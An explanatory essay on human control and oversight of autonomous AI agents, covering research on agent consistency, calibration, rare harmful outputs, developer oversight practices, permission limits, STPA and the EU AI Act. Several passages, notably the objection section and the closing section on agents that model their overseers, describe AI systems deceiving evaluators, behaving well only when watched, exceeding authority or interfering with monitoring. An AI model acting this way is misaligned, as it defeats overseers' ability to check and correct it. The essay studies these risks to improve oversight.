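The table shows whether each standard is met, assuming the owner knows whether the door is open. It includes a third case, in which she stays to watch and can stop the robot within three seconds.

| Standard | Door closed, owner out | Door open, owner out | Door open, owner watching |
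|---|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | No | No | No |
| Outcome prediction | Yes: a clean floor | Yes: the robot escapes | Yes: a clean floor |
| Bound prediction | Yes: it stays in the room | No useful limit | Yes: it stays within a metre of the door |
| Steering (*Elbow Room*) | No | No | Yes |
| Reliably achieving goals (Chin and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

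Neither action prediction nor outcome prediction can distinguish a robot safely cleaning a room from one loose in the street, because action prediction fails in every case and outcome prediction succeeds in every case. Bound prediction does better, but some bounds are no use to the owner. When she is out and the door is open, for example, she still knows that the robot can't travel much more than a kilometre in an hour.

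Dennett's definition seems too strict when the door is closed. The owner can't stop or steer the robot while she is out, so for that hour she controls it no more than a stone she has thrown, even though the room keeps it out of trouble. She comes closer to meeting the definition if we apply it to the floor instead of the robot, since she can get the floor clean by starting the robot and leaving.

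The robot meets the tracking condition in the closed room because few moral reasons are relevant there and the walls ensure that it complies with the main one. In the street, an approaching cyclist is a good reason to stop, but the robot cannot detect the cyclist. It could also fail the condition indoors if somebody dropped an earring on the carpet.

Tracing is satisfied even when the robot escapes, because the owner understood how it moved and left it running with the door open, so she is responsible for what happens. Holding her responsible helps a cyclist who wants compensation, but it doesn't stop the robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require tracking as well as tracing, so overall their account leads to the same verdicts as that of Chin and colleagues.

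### A revised criterion

The examples support a narrower criterion than the original. A person controls an autonomous system for some purpose if they can predict limits on what it will do until they can next correct it, can accept anything within those limits, and have a working way to correct it.

The eclipse and the runaway train fail this test because nobody can correct their course, and the mastiff fails because the child can't pull it back. The thermostat passes, as does the vacuum cleaner when the door is closed or the owner is watching. Locking the vacuum cleaner in a cupboard would keep it within strict limits, but an owner who wanted a clean floor wouldn't accept those limits.

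Limits and correction can partly make up for each other. Suppose a robot moves at 30 centimetres per second. If its owner can stop it within three seconds, it gets at most 90 centimetres past the door. If she looks up only once a minute, it can get 18 metres away. With a road five metres from the door, she can leave the door open if she can stop the robot within three seconds, but has to close it if she checks only once a minute.

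Chin and colleagues' definition and the tracking condition lead to the same conclusions about the vacuum cleaner, but the revised criterion makes it clearer what to check. The owner can measure the robot's speed, the distance to the road and her own reaction time, whereas "reliably" and "relevant reasons" require more judgement. The criterion doesn't identify who is responsible when something goes wrong, so a law would still need something like tracing.

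The best objection is that the limits themselves rest on predictions about the machine. A closed door contains the vacuum cleaner because the robot can't turn a handle and doesn't try to. A more capable robot might learn to open the door, wait until its owner looked away, or persuade her that it didn't need watching. Whether the limits held would then depend on the robot's goals and reasoning ability. The owner would need to predict what it would do about the door, even if she didn't need to predict its path across the floor, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could fairly reply that the revised criterion still depended on prediction.

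This objection has less force when a limit depends only on what a machine can physically do. Checking that a robot has no arm is much easier than predicting what it would do with one. But people usually want machines that can do more, and Chin and colleagues describe a tension between a system's capacity and its alignment with its owner's goals. A delivery company that gives its drivers more discretion can respond better to a closed road, but the drivers also have more ways to act against its interests. The owner of a thermostat or a simple vacuum cleaner can assume that the machine won't interfere with its own limits, but the owner of a more capable system has to establish this separately and may not be able to.

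## How predictable are current AI agents?

The owner of a vacuum cleaner can measure its speed and its distance from the road, but it is harder to know what to measure in today's AI agents. Most of these agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Researchers usually run them on many tasks and measure three things, all of which people tend to call predictability: whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether an outsider can forecast how well it will do.

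An agent can be predictable in one way but not in another. If it fails every task but always reports success, its results are perfectly repeatable, but its confidence doesn't indicate whether it succeeded. If it has a random 50% chance of solving each task, its results vary between attempts, yet an outsider can be almost certain that it will solve between 450 and 550 of its next 1,000 tasks.

### Two agents with the same score

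Suppose two agents each solve half of their tasks. One always solves the same half, while the other has an even chance of solving any task each time it tries. A test that runs every task once would give them about the same score. After a week, though, a user of the consistent agent would know which tasks to give it. A user of the erratic agent wouldn't, but could get about half of the failed tasks solved by asking it to try again.

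Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a measure that separates the two. It uses a standard way of splitting up errors:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that varies between attempts. If an agent solves a pass-or-fail task with probability p, its average error on that task is 1 − p, which splits into a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the total variance across all tasks divided by the total error.

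For the consistent agent, p is always 0 or 1, so the variance and the error-incoherence are both zero. For the erratic agent, each task has an error of 0.5, of which 0.25 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.5. On pass-or-fail tasks, if we pick one of the agent's failures at random, the error-incoherence is the chance that another attempt at the same task would succeed.

### Longer runs, less consistent errors

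Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software problems and automatic tests check their code. The team collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and two alternative versions gave similar results.

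Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and the number of actions they took. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but almost the same accuracy.

The effect of model size was less clear. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, but the trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

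Averaging several answers helped, as theory predicts, because it reduces variance, though it does not change bias. With ten independent answers, the variance falls to a tenth. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't use averaging to undo an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

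### Criticism of the measure

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that this measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent, even though it is rarely wrong.

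The formula supports his point. If an agent has the same chance p of solving each task, its error-incoherence is p. An agent that solves each task 99% of the time therefore scores 0.99, far above the erratic agent's 0.5, even though a prediction that it will succeed is right 99% of the time. A high score means that the agent's failures, however rare, are hard to predict from its earlier attempts at the same tasks, not that the agent is hard to predict overall.

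RobertM also thought that the paper overemphasized the cases in which larger models were more incoherent. He pointed out that with Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. He argued that none of these experiments justified conclusions about superintelligent systems.

Two of the researchers replied in the comments. One agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for alignment. The other apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error, not to change its mix of bias and variance, so greater capability needn't make the remaining errors more consistent. He also preferred RobertM's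 nearly perfect model to one with consistent errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from one attempt to the next.

In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding. That seems right. The replies are less convincing about deception. One of the researchers wrote that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But RobertM noted that such an AI might behave well while people were measuring it, and then its bias wouldn't appear in the data.

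Even the most robust finding has an alternative explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the pattern may come from the questions and not from the models. This matters to anyone who wants to know why the errors vary. It matters less to someone supervising an agent, who can treat an unusually long run as a warning sign either way. A third post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the single figure combines failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

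### Do agents get the same result twice?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measured consistency directly, counting successes and failures equally. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for a simulated airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

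Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail, or changed details such as date formats. From these runs they calculated twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability (by which they mean how well an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety.

Their measure of outcome consistency for a task that an agent solves with probability p is

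(2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. The agent that always solves the same half scores 1, and the agent with an even chance on every task scores 0. The table adds three more agents for comparison.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 0.9 | 0.64 |
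| 99% chance on every task | 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Outcome consistency is closer to what a user means by predictable, since it gives the 99% agent a high score. But with only five attempts, the agent with an even chance would score about 0.2 on average by luck, instead of 0, so low scores are a little too high.

All 15 models had low or modest outcome consistency, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the output wherever the settings allowed. Tiny rounding differences and changes in server load still cause some variation. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

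The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. An observer could therefore predict that an agent would search the web, read files and run code, but not which it would do next. The amount of computation also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score (an average of consistency, robustness and predictability) improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured airline tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when a user reworded the same request.

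An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one might argue that reliability will follow as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but point out that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The table is consistent with their view, as two agents with the same 50% success rate can have the highest and lowest possible consistency. But consistency also rises from 0.64 to 0.96 as the success rate on every task goes from 90% to 99%, so the argument could become stronger quite quickly for tasks that agents nearly always complete.

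The study has important limits. It covers two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and uses a single software setup for each. Another setup might produce different results with the same models. The safety scores also depend on evaluations by another language model, GPT-4o.

### Do agents know when they have failed?

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should succeed on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Both of the agents that solve half their tasks could be well calibrated by reporting 50% every time, but those reports wouldn't help a user decide which results to check.

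Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination. They paired every success with every failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. The consistent agent could get a perfect score by reporting 100% for the tasks it always solves and 0% for the others. The erratic agent couldn't do this before starting a task, because nothing about the task determines whether the agent will succeed, although it might notice afterwards that something had gone wrong.

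The agents rated their confidence after each task, when they could look back over everything they had done. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, above all in Anthropic's. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated and Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench every model was still badly overconfident, with modest improvements only in the newer Claude models.

Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. Even on τ-bench, most agents' ratings were almost useless for choosing which results to accept, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. An agent can thus become better at estimating how often it fails without becoming much better at recognising which of its attempts failed.

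Assessing an agent's behavior afterwards is also easier than predicting it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success before they attempted each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. All of them were overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. The study used models without extended reasoning for this test, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before giving its estimate.

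### Can outsiders forecast where an agent will succeed?

People are not especially good at predicting what a language model can do. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it can answer another. They found that when mistakes were serious, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to give them. Someone who can solve a hard equation can nearly always do simple arithmetic, but the same inference is much less reliable for a language model.

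A more systematic approach is to rate what each task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) used a language model to rate tasks on 18 scales, which cover kinds of reasoning and knowledge as well as features such as how unusual a task is. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the collection has 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, with 289,944 ratings.

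To forecast how a new AI system will do, researchers run it on these items and train a simple program to predict success from the 18 ratings. They can then rate a task the system has never attempted and estimate the system's chance of success. This should work well for an agent that always fails the same kinds of task, but if an agent has an even chance on every task, the best possible forecast is always 50%. The method is also less informative about agents that spend hours working with tools, because the items are written questions.

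*BRIDGE* (2026) reduces the demands to a single number, the time a person would need. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it and converts that into human working time. By this measure, the best model in the study had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about two hours. The length of task that models could complete at that rate was doubling roughly every six months. The measure is useful for planning, but either of the two agents could have a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks.

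Forecasts of average scores can be quite accurate. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models, then used one to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software benchmark, for the beginning of 2026. The forecast was 54% for agents with a basic setup and 87% for the best ones. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the forecast for the best agents, which Pimpale and colleagues had worried might be too low.

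### Estimating rare behaviour

An average score reveals little about an action that an agent takes once in a million runs. If a company tests a model on 1,000 requests and then receives a billion, it will probably see behaviour that never occurred in testing.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a harmful response to each test request, even if the model never produced one. They then extrapolated from how the highest of these probabilities rose as the number of requests grew.

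Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of about one in 60. A company could therefore learn from 1,000 tests, even if none produced a harmful response, that it should expect harmful responses when it handles many more requests.

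The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When it used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all settings tested, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean an actual risk of one in 100. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

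The forecasts depend on users sending the same kinds of request as the testers did. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They also tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, well short of a billion requests.

Even a single request can produce rare responses when it is repeated many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. When each model answered every request 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%.

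These figures depend heavily on the program that judged the answers. If it flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would wrongly report a harmful answer to 63% of requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the program made this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common and corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and slightly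 rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also searches for rare events in a model's internal activity. Knowing how often a behaviour happens doesn't tell us what it will look like. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether current methods can produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour with little compute. They generated a billion responses from a small Qwen model to find out what the real examples looked like, and chose 21 test cases of simple behaviours, such as swearing or switching to Chinese, with probabilities from one in ten to one in 100,000. No method produced representative examples with little compute. Writing special instructions for the model took little compute but gave unrepresentative examples, while training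 it on real examples worked better but first required finding enough of them.

### Do the results apply to newer models?

Hägele and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced all of them. The Claude models in the study by Jones and colleagues are even older. Rabanser and colleagues covered much more recent models, but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

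*AgentTime* (2026) did test those two, but only on how well they could forecast the time they would take to complete tasks. Both predicted that they would be slightly faster than other leading AI agents, and their forecasts were closer to the time agents actually needed on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This is some evidence of how well newer agents can predict their own work, but it doesn't show whether they would get the same result twice or recognise a failure.

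Even a recent measurement may not apply to an agent that has since been modified. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability is valid only for the exact configuration tested and may no longer hold if the model, its instructions or its tools change. Wallach raised the same problem for software updates to weapons. The basic consistency test by Rabanser and colleagues takes 955 runs, so a company could repeat it after every major update. The 10,000-sample test of harmful answers takes more than three million responses for each model, or about 300,000 with the faster method.

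## What follows for human oversight of autonomous AI?

Under the revised criterion, people control an AI agent only if they can predict the limits of its behavior, those limits are acceptable, and they have a working way to correct it. Human oversight tries to meet these conditions through a feedback loop. The overseer has to see what the agent is doing, judge whether it is acceptable, act in time if it isn't, and undo any harm. Unpredictability makes all of this harder, but better forecasts of the agent's next step are often not the most useful remedy.

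### How developers supervise coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and found four forms of oversight.

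Developers set limits in advance by writing standing instructions for the agent, and one kept a list of things it must never delete. They also planned the work with the agent, which usually meant agreeing on a design and splitting the job into small pieces. They could monitor the agent live, reading its logs and stopping it if necessary, but rarely did. They talked most about reviewing the finished code.

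Several participants described agents as unpredictable. One said that an agent sometimes follows instructions, but "sometimes it tries to go on a tangent and do its own stuff". Another found that an agent left to work alone made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then a conflicting one hours later. A third noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for.

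The developers mostly responded by giving the agent fewer decisions to make. A small task with a specified input and output can go wrong in fewer ways, and the developer sees the result sooner. This is the same remedy as checking the bouncing robot every second instead of every minute.

Twelve of the participants worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and most had generous AI budgets. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they seldom felt a need to watch them live. The study is good evidence that these forms of oversight exist, but it can't show how common they are or how well they work, especially with newer agents that run for much longer.

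### Seeing and judging

An overseer who can't predict where an agent will go wrong doesn't know what to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that checking everything is often impossible. An agent produces plans, reasoning, requests to other programs and finished work faster than its user can meaningfully review them. Many agents also ask for permission as they work, and users who keep getting these requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this "approval fatigue".

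Occasional errors make it especially hard for a reviewer to stay attentive. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 200 would cause harm, the reviewer should reject one request every two days, on average, and approve about 199 others. Every request needs the same care unless the harmful ones follow a pattern, in which case the reviewer can concentrate on the requests that fit it.

People who can't check everything use shortcuts. Participants in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues often assumed that an agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. They skimmed summaries and tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One participant had released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

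These shortcuts replace one prediction with another. A developer who reads only the plan no longer has to foresee each line of code, but has to assume that the agent will keep to the plan. That assumption is risky when the agent is unpredictable. Unpredictability also makes corrections more work, because an agent asked to fix one fault may change something elsewhere. Some developers therefore felt they had to review all the code again after every fix.

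Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people get worse at oversight the more they do it. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators of automated systems lose the skills they need to take over when the automation fails. Training agents on users' approvals could make the problem worse, because tired users may approve whatever is easiest to skim and so teach agents to produce more of it.

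The evidence for this long-term decline is weaker than the evidence for overload. It comes from a position paper that relies on other people's studies. One of these found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, a task quite different from supervising an agent. The position paper also relies on the developer interviews, but Passi is an author of both papers, so the two papers aren't independent.

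New users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and Cosmic reports that this rises to over 40% by a user's 750th session. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so the rise in automatic approval may not be a sign of complacency. These users seem to intervene when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. Whether this is better oversight depends on how many problems they miss, which the figures don't show.

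A company can test how well a reviewer catches an agent's errors by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer misses three of ten, the company shouldn't rely on that reviewer alone to catch real ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of test, along with breaks and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results.

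### How much can one reviewer read?

An agent can produce far more work than a person can check, as one large software project shows. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, into Rust. Sumner says that the change added over a million lines and that he monitored the work for most of 11 days (quoted in Willison, 2026).

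Suppose a reviewer spends eight hours on each of those days, 88 hours in total, reading the new code. The reading speeds in the table are assumptions. The slower two allow careful checking, while the fastest is a skim at just over a line per second.

| Lines read per hour | Hours to read a million lines | Share read in 88 hours | Reviewers needed to finish in 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 57 |
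| 400 | 2,500 | 3.5% | 29 |
| 4,000 | 250 | 35% | 3 |

A full-time reviewer is a generous assumption, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who read 400 lines an hour for 20 hours a week would need 125 weeks, or almost two and a half years, to read one million lines. *The Rustification of Bun* puts the project's peak output at about 1,300 lines a minute. Keeping up with that would have taken 195 people, each reading 400 lines an hour at the same time.

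Reading a random sample of the code is a partial solution. A reviewer who reads 3.5% of the lines has a 3.5% chance of seeing a fault that appears on one line. If the agent makes the same mistake on 100 scattered lines, the chance of seeing at least one of them is 97%. Sampling catches consistent errors much more reliably than isolated ones, so an agent whose errors are unpredictable is harder to check even if it makes no more of them.

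Sumner read only some of the output himself. He relied on a test suite with a million assertions (checks that the program gives the right result) and changed the agents' working process when he found problems. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that each saved set of changes also had to go through two critical reviews, which other AI agents could do as fast as the code was written. Two reviews that each miss a certain fault 20% of the time will both miss it 4% of the time if their misses are independent, but 20% of the time if they miss it in the same cases.

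This project was unusually well suited to automatic checking because the new program could be compared with the old one. An agent that negotiates a contract or designs a new product has no such reference. Its overseer may still not need to see everything, since the data-rate theorem requires only enough information to correct a system's errors, but nobody has worked out how much that is for an AI agent.

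### Acting in time and undoing harm

If people can't predict when an agent will go wrong, they have to keep watching it or accept a delay before they respond. An agent that takes one action every two seconds takes 150 actions in five minutes, so a developer who steps away for that long may return to a very different project. Wiener had this worry about fast machines. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) add in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an overseer who is too slow to react has to rely on predictions, which may be poor for a fast and complex AI system.

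Stopping an agent is also easier than steering it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent mid-task didn't work, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting is tolerable if it wastes only ten minutes of computing, but not if the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that emergency switches will work well for agents, because someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger a shutdown. This is a good objection to automatic switches. A person with a stop button can respond to an event that nobody listed, but has to notice it first.

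Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. Programmers routinely keep old versions of their code, so an agent's bad edit is usually easy to reverse. But a backup can't recall a confidential email or restore trust in the company that sent it. Unpredictability also makes preparation harder, because people have to make the backup before they know what the agent will damage.

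### Limiting what an agent can do

Designers can allow for unpredictability by restricting an agent's permissions so that its worst possible action is tolerable. Suppose an airline's customer service agent can issue refunds of up to £200 each, and no more than 50 a day, with the payment system enforcing both limits. The agent can't pay out more than £10,000 a day, however strangely it behaves. The airline can lose at most £10,000 before staff notice a problem if they check the refunds every morning, or £70,000 if they check once a week.

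An airline whose AI issues refunds doesn't need to know who will get one. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Nobody could have been expected to predict the fish order, but a spending cap limits the cost of any order, whether or not anyone predicted it.

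Such a limit has to be outside the agent's control. The developers in the interview study used both written instructions and technical restrictions. An instruction not to delete files works only if the agent follows it, but an agent whose account lacks permission to delete files cannot delete them unless the permission system has a flaw.

How people write the limits also affects how much they have to predict. A list of permitted actions blocks everything else, so its author has to foresee what the job requires rather than every way it could go wrong, while a list of forbidden actions protects only against the dangers its author thought of. Mistakes in a list of permitted actions usually cause inconvenience, such as a passenger waiting for a refund because the agent has already issued the 50 it is allowed that day. But if the agent has to ask for extra permission too often, approval fatigue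 becomes a problem again.

Whoever sets permission limits still has to predict that the payment system will enforce them, that no manager will raise them without thinking, and that the permitted actions are harmless in combination. They also have to know which harms to limit. The £10,000 cap, for example, doesn't stop the agent from cancelling a passenger's booking on the day of a funeral.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

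Safety engineers have a method for finding such gaps. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed from her accident model STAMP, treats accidents as failures of control and not only as failures of parts. Barrett and colleagues apply it to systems that contain AI. The analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
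2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what feedback they receive.
3. Find control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each of these could come about.

A control action can be unsafe if the controller fails to take it when it is needed, takes it when it isn't, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time. For example, an operator may be able to pause an agent that is moving records between two databases. If the operator doesn't pause it when it starts deleting records, the data are lost. Pausing it when nothing is wrong could leave half the records in each database. The operator may also pause it after the deletion, or let it resume before anyone has fixed the fault.

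An analyst can find all four problems without predicting whether the agent will ever delete a record. The remedies may not require a prediction either. For example, the company could keep the old database until somebody has checked the new one.

The method also examines the controller's "process model", which for a human overseer is their understanding of the agent. An overseer may misjudge the agent's goals or abilities, or fail to notice that an update has changed it. Barrett and colleagues add that people may not shut a system down even when they know they should, because their business depends on it.

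Oversight can also weaken after a period without accidents, because people tend to relax precautions. A system with a 2% chance of a serious accident each month still has a 78% chance of getting through a year without one. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits and formal procedures for managing changes.

Analysts using STPA search systematically for what could go wrong instead of forecasting what an agent will do. They still have to imagine the possible losses and model the control structure correctly, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no such method is guaranteed to find every hazard. Their example, an AI that monitors chats for bomb threats, is hypothetical. They studied only a simple arrangement in which people control a system containing AI, and left out groups of interacting agents.

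### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has an article on human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain uses in education, employment and justice, and AI in some regulated products. In the consolidated text that the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

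- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and "unexpected performance"
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The article therefore requires overseers to understand a system and be able to intervene, but not to predict its next action. Its reference to unexpected performance implies that a system will sometimes surprise them. The article does require some foresight, because oversight must address risks from intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Understanding a system's limitations also lets overseers make some predictions about it.

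These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. The regulation lists "unpredictable model behaviour", along with bias and poor accuracy, among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, so the law treats unpredictability as a risk to manage rather than a reason to ban a system.

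Gardhouse and colleagues criticise Article 14 for resting on the naive assumption that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse it. This seems partly unfair, because a law can set a requirement that some products can't meet. If nobody can stop an agent safely, one could conclude that the law bars its provider from selling it for high-risk uses.

Their other criticisms are stronger. Many agents don't count as high-risk, so the article doesn't cover them. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisations that use the system, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige those organisations to carry out the measures. The organisations must assign oversight to competent people, but competence alone isn't enough for someone to read a million lines in 11 days.

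### Agents that model their overseers

One important difference between an AI agent and these simple systems is that the agent may have a model of the people who supervise it, as Barrett and colleagues point out, and may act on that model. A thermostat behaves the same whether or not the householder is looking at it, and the bouncing robot has no model of its observer. An agent that does have such a model may predict its overseers better than they can predict it. AI companies have disclosed recent incidents in which their agents exceeded their authority or interfered with human monitoring.

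An agent that models its overseer can make the feedback its overseer receives misleading, much as an enemy can by tampering with a sensor. If the agent behaves differently when it expects a check, its record under observation may reveal little about the rest of its work. Overseers can reduce this problem by making their checks unpredictable. They can also rely more on limits that hold regardless of the agent's goals, since an agent without access to a bank account can't transfer money from it, however well it models its overseer.

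Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to identify the models for which this matters most. They score a model on three factors: whether it pursues goals people didn't intend, whether it can cause serious harm, and whether it can continue despite monitoring. They divide these factors into 13 aspects, measure them with 29 tests, and multiply the three factor scores because, in their view, loss of control requires all three at once.

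Two models can get the same total for different reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 multiply to 0.064, and so do three scores of 0.4. The first model is much more dangerous if its monitoring fails, so an overseer should look at the separate factors as well as the total.

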